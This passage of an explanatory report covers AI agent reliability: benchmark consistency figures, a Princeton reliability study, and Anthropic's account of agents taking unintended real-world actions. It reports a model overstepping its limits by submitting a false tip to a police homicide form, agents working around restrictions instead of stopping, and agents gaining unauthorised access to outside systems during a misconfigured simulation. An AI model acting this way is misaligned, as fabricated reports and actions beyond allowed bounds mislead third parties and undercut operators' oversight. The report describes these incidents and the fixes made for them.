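| *One Success Isn't Reliability* | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20 | 59.2% | 88.6% | 25.4% |
| *One Success Isn't Reliability* | Kimi-K3 | 20 | n/a | 93.9% | 17.6% |
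| *E-Bench* | Kimi-K3 | 3 | 73.8% | 87.6% | 58.8% |
| *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* | Claude Opus 5 | 3 | n/a | 96.5% | 77.1% |
| *CRM-Agent-Bench* | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3 | 85.5% | n/a | 78.2% |

Rows with different numbers of runs aren't comparable, because succeeding 20 times in a row is much harder than succeeding three times. Within the 20-run benchmark, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 4.6 have nearly the same average accuracy, but Astra's pass^20, the share of tasks solved in all 20 runs, is almost twice as high. Kimi-K3, an open-weight Chinese model, solved nearly every task at least once but very few every time. It would suit someone who can reliably check its results, but not unattended work.

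A model's average score can stay the same while its results on individual tasks change. On CRM-Agent-Bench, Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 480 of the 555 tasks in both the second and third rounds, but 15 tasks went from success to failure and 15 went the other way. Most of its failures were on the same tasks each time, though. It solved 78.2% of the tasks in all three rounds, compared with the 63% expected if every task had the same 85.5% chance of success.

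Which of two strong models is better can depend on the measure a user needs. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), where agents work on unfamiliar codebases, Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit in 26.6% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 23.4%. Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once in five runs on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for Astra, but Astra earned it in all five runs on 15 tasks, compared with 9 for Opus 5.5.

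Repeated runs also reveal differences in reliability between models that can solve similar numbers of tasks. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) ran each model five times on 467 long workflows. The share of tasks solved at least once ranged only from 85.4% to 92.3% across the models, while the share solved all five times (pass^5) ranged from 42.2% to 86.1%. GPT-5.4-mini's pass^5 was 26.3 points below its average accuracy. The gap was 1.8 to 3.8 points for the strongest models, so their successes on this benchmark were nearly always repeatable.

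More thinking adds little consistency on simple questions. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 got 87.8% of questions right in all four runs at its highest effort setting and 85.1% at its lowest. The difference was within the margin of error, although the highest setting used 20 times as many thinking tokens. Over families of related questions, the high-effort figure fell to 63.0%. A model can therefore be more reliable at repeating a correct answer than at answering similar questions.

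### Whether reliability has kept up with accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues, from Kapoor and Narayanan's group at Princeton, measured reliability in four parts: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They combined the first three into an overall score. Across models from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5, this score rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose substantially.

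Consistency applies to the steps an agent takes as well as its final result. Across repeated runs, agents tended to choose the same kinds of action but in different orders, and the amount of computation varied a lot, especially on GAIA. The researchers had turned off random sampling in every model that allowed it, so the remaining variation in those models comes from sources such as rounding differences between servers.

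Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a problem and so vary more between runs. Another possible reason is that a model also counts as consistent if it fails the same task every time.

Robustness is the share of accuracy an agent keeps when conditions change. Most models kept nearly all their accuracy when a fifth of their tool calls hit injected faults, or when tools changed their data formats. That fits the evidence that models handle failures well when a tool reports them, since many of these faults, such as timeouts, produce an error. Rewording an instruction, such as changing "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan", lowered accuracy more, noticeably so for some models.

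The τ-bench trend is based on only 26 airline tasks, because 24 of the original 50 contained errors such as wrong answer keys. GAIA has 165 tasks, so its flat result is better supported. The researchers used only one harness per benchmark, and another could give different results. The newest models they tested date from mid-2026, before GPT-6 Astra, whose consistency in the 20-run benchmark suggests that reliability may now be improving faster. But no study has yet tested the newest models on the whole set of measures.

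### When a wrong inference becomes an action

When a chatbot draws a wrong conclusion, the user can still reject its answer, but an agent with tools can act on the conclusion by sending a payment or deleting a file. The recovery rate in the earlier formula helps only if the agent catches the mistake before the action takes effect.

Rabanser and colleagues scored safety by multiplying how often an agent breaks a rule by how serious the violations are, then subtracting the result from 1. On τ-bench, the newest models broke far fewer rules, but charging or refunding the wrong amount remained the most common violation for all models. Averages like this hide rare but severe violations. An agent that commits minor violations (weight 0.25) in 10% of runs scores 0.975, the same as one that commits severe violations (weight 1) in 2.5% of runs. The researchers exclude safety from their overall score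 for a similar reason.

#### The false police tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which its models took unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the effects minimal and says it notified each agency.

In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved homicide and had a police tip form. The model wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the site gave no description. Then it submitted the form. Anthropic currently thinks the model was producing example content, not trying to deceive anyone. The same text would have been harmless if the model had not had a tool that could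 submit forms.

The model's instructions banned logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes the report as saying that they "did not rule out form submissions". A list of forbidden actions fails whenever its author overlooks one. Listing the permitted actions instead would have blocked the form by default.

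The model sent the tip on 18 July, but the police site marked it as spam and it never reached homicide investigators. Anthropic discovered the tip only on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay unacceptable. A wrong answer in a test affects only the score, so evaluators can find it whenever they read the results, but this mistake had already reached a real police site.

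#### Persistence

Anthropic describes most of the cases as persistence, in which a model that can't complete a task "works around a restriction instead of stopping", according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). This complicates efforts to improve recovery, because an agent should try another route after a broken link but may break a rule by doing so after a refusal. Training that rewards finished tasks could encourage both behaviors, though Anthropic's cases don't establish that it did.

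Long runs add another risk. When a harness compresses the context to save space, the summary may drop a safety rule given at the start of the run because the rule has not come up since. *The Horizon Gap* attributes this to keeping only what seems relevant to the task. The agent then no longer has the rule in its context when it could take the forbidden action.

An agent can also have false information about its surroundings. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines incidents in which models were told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet, and they gained unauthorised access to outside systems.

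#### What Anthropic changed

By the time it published the October report, Anthropic had turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), it also built tools that blocked every case in the report in testing, moved some public evaluations offline or stopped running them, and began moving its internal agents to centrally managed, contained systems. It is also changing its training, but acknowledges that training alone isn't yet enough.

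Blocking the known cases doesn't show how well the tools will catch new ones, and an agent that needs the internet to do its job can't be cut off from it. Rabanser and colleagues recommend that reliability requirements rise with an agent's autonomy. They point out that coding assistants became popular despite imperfect reliability because a person reviews their work before it takes effect. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be useful when a person reviews its work but unacceptable when it acts on its own.
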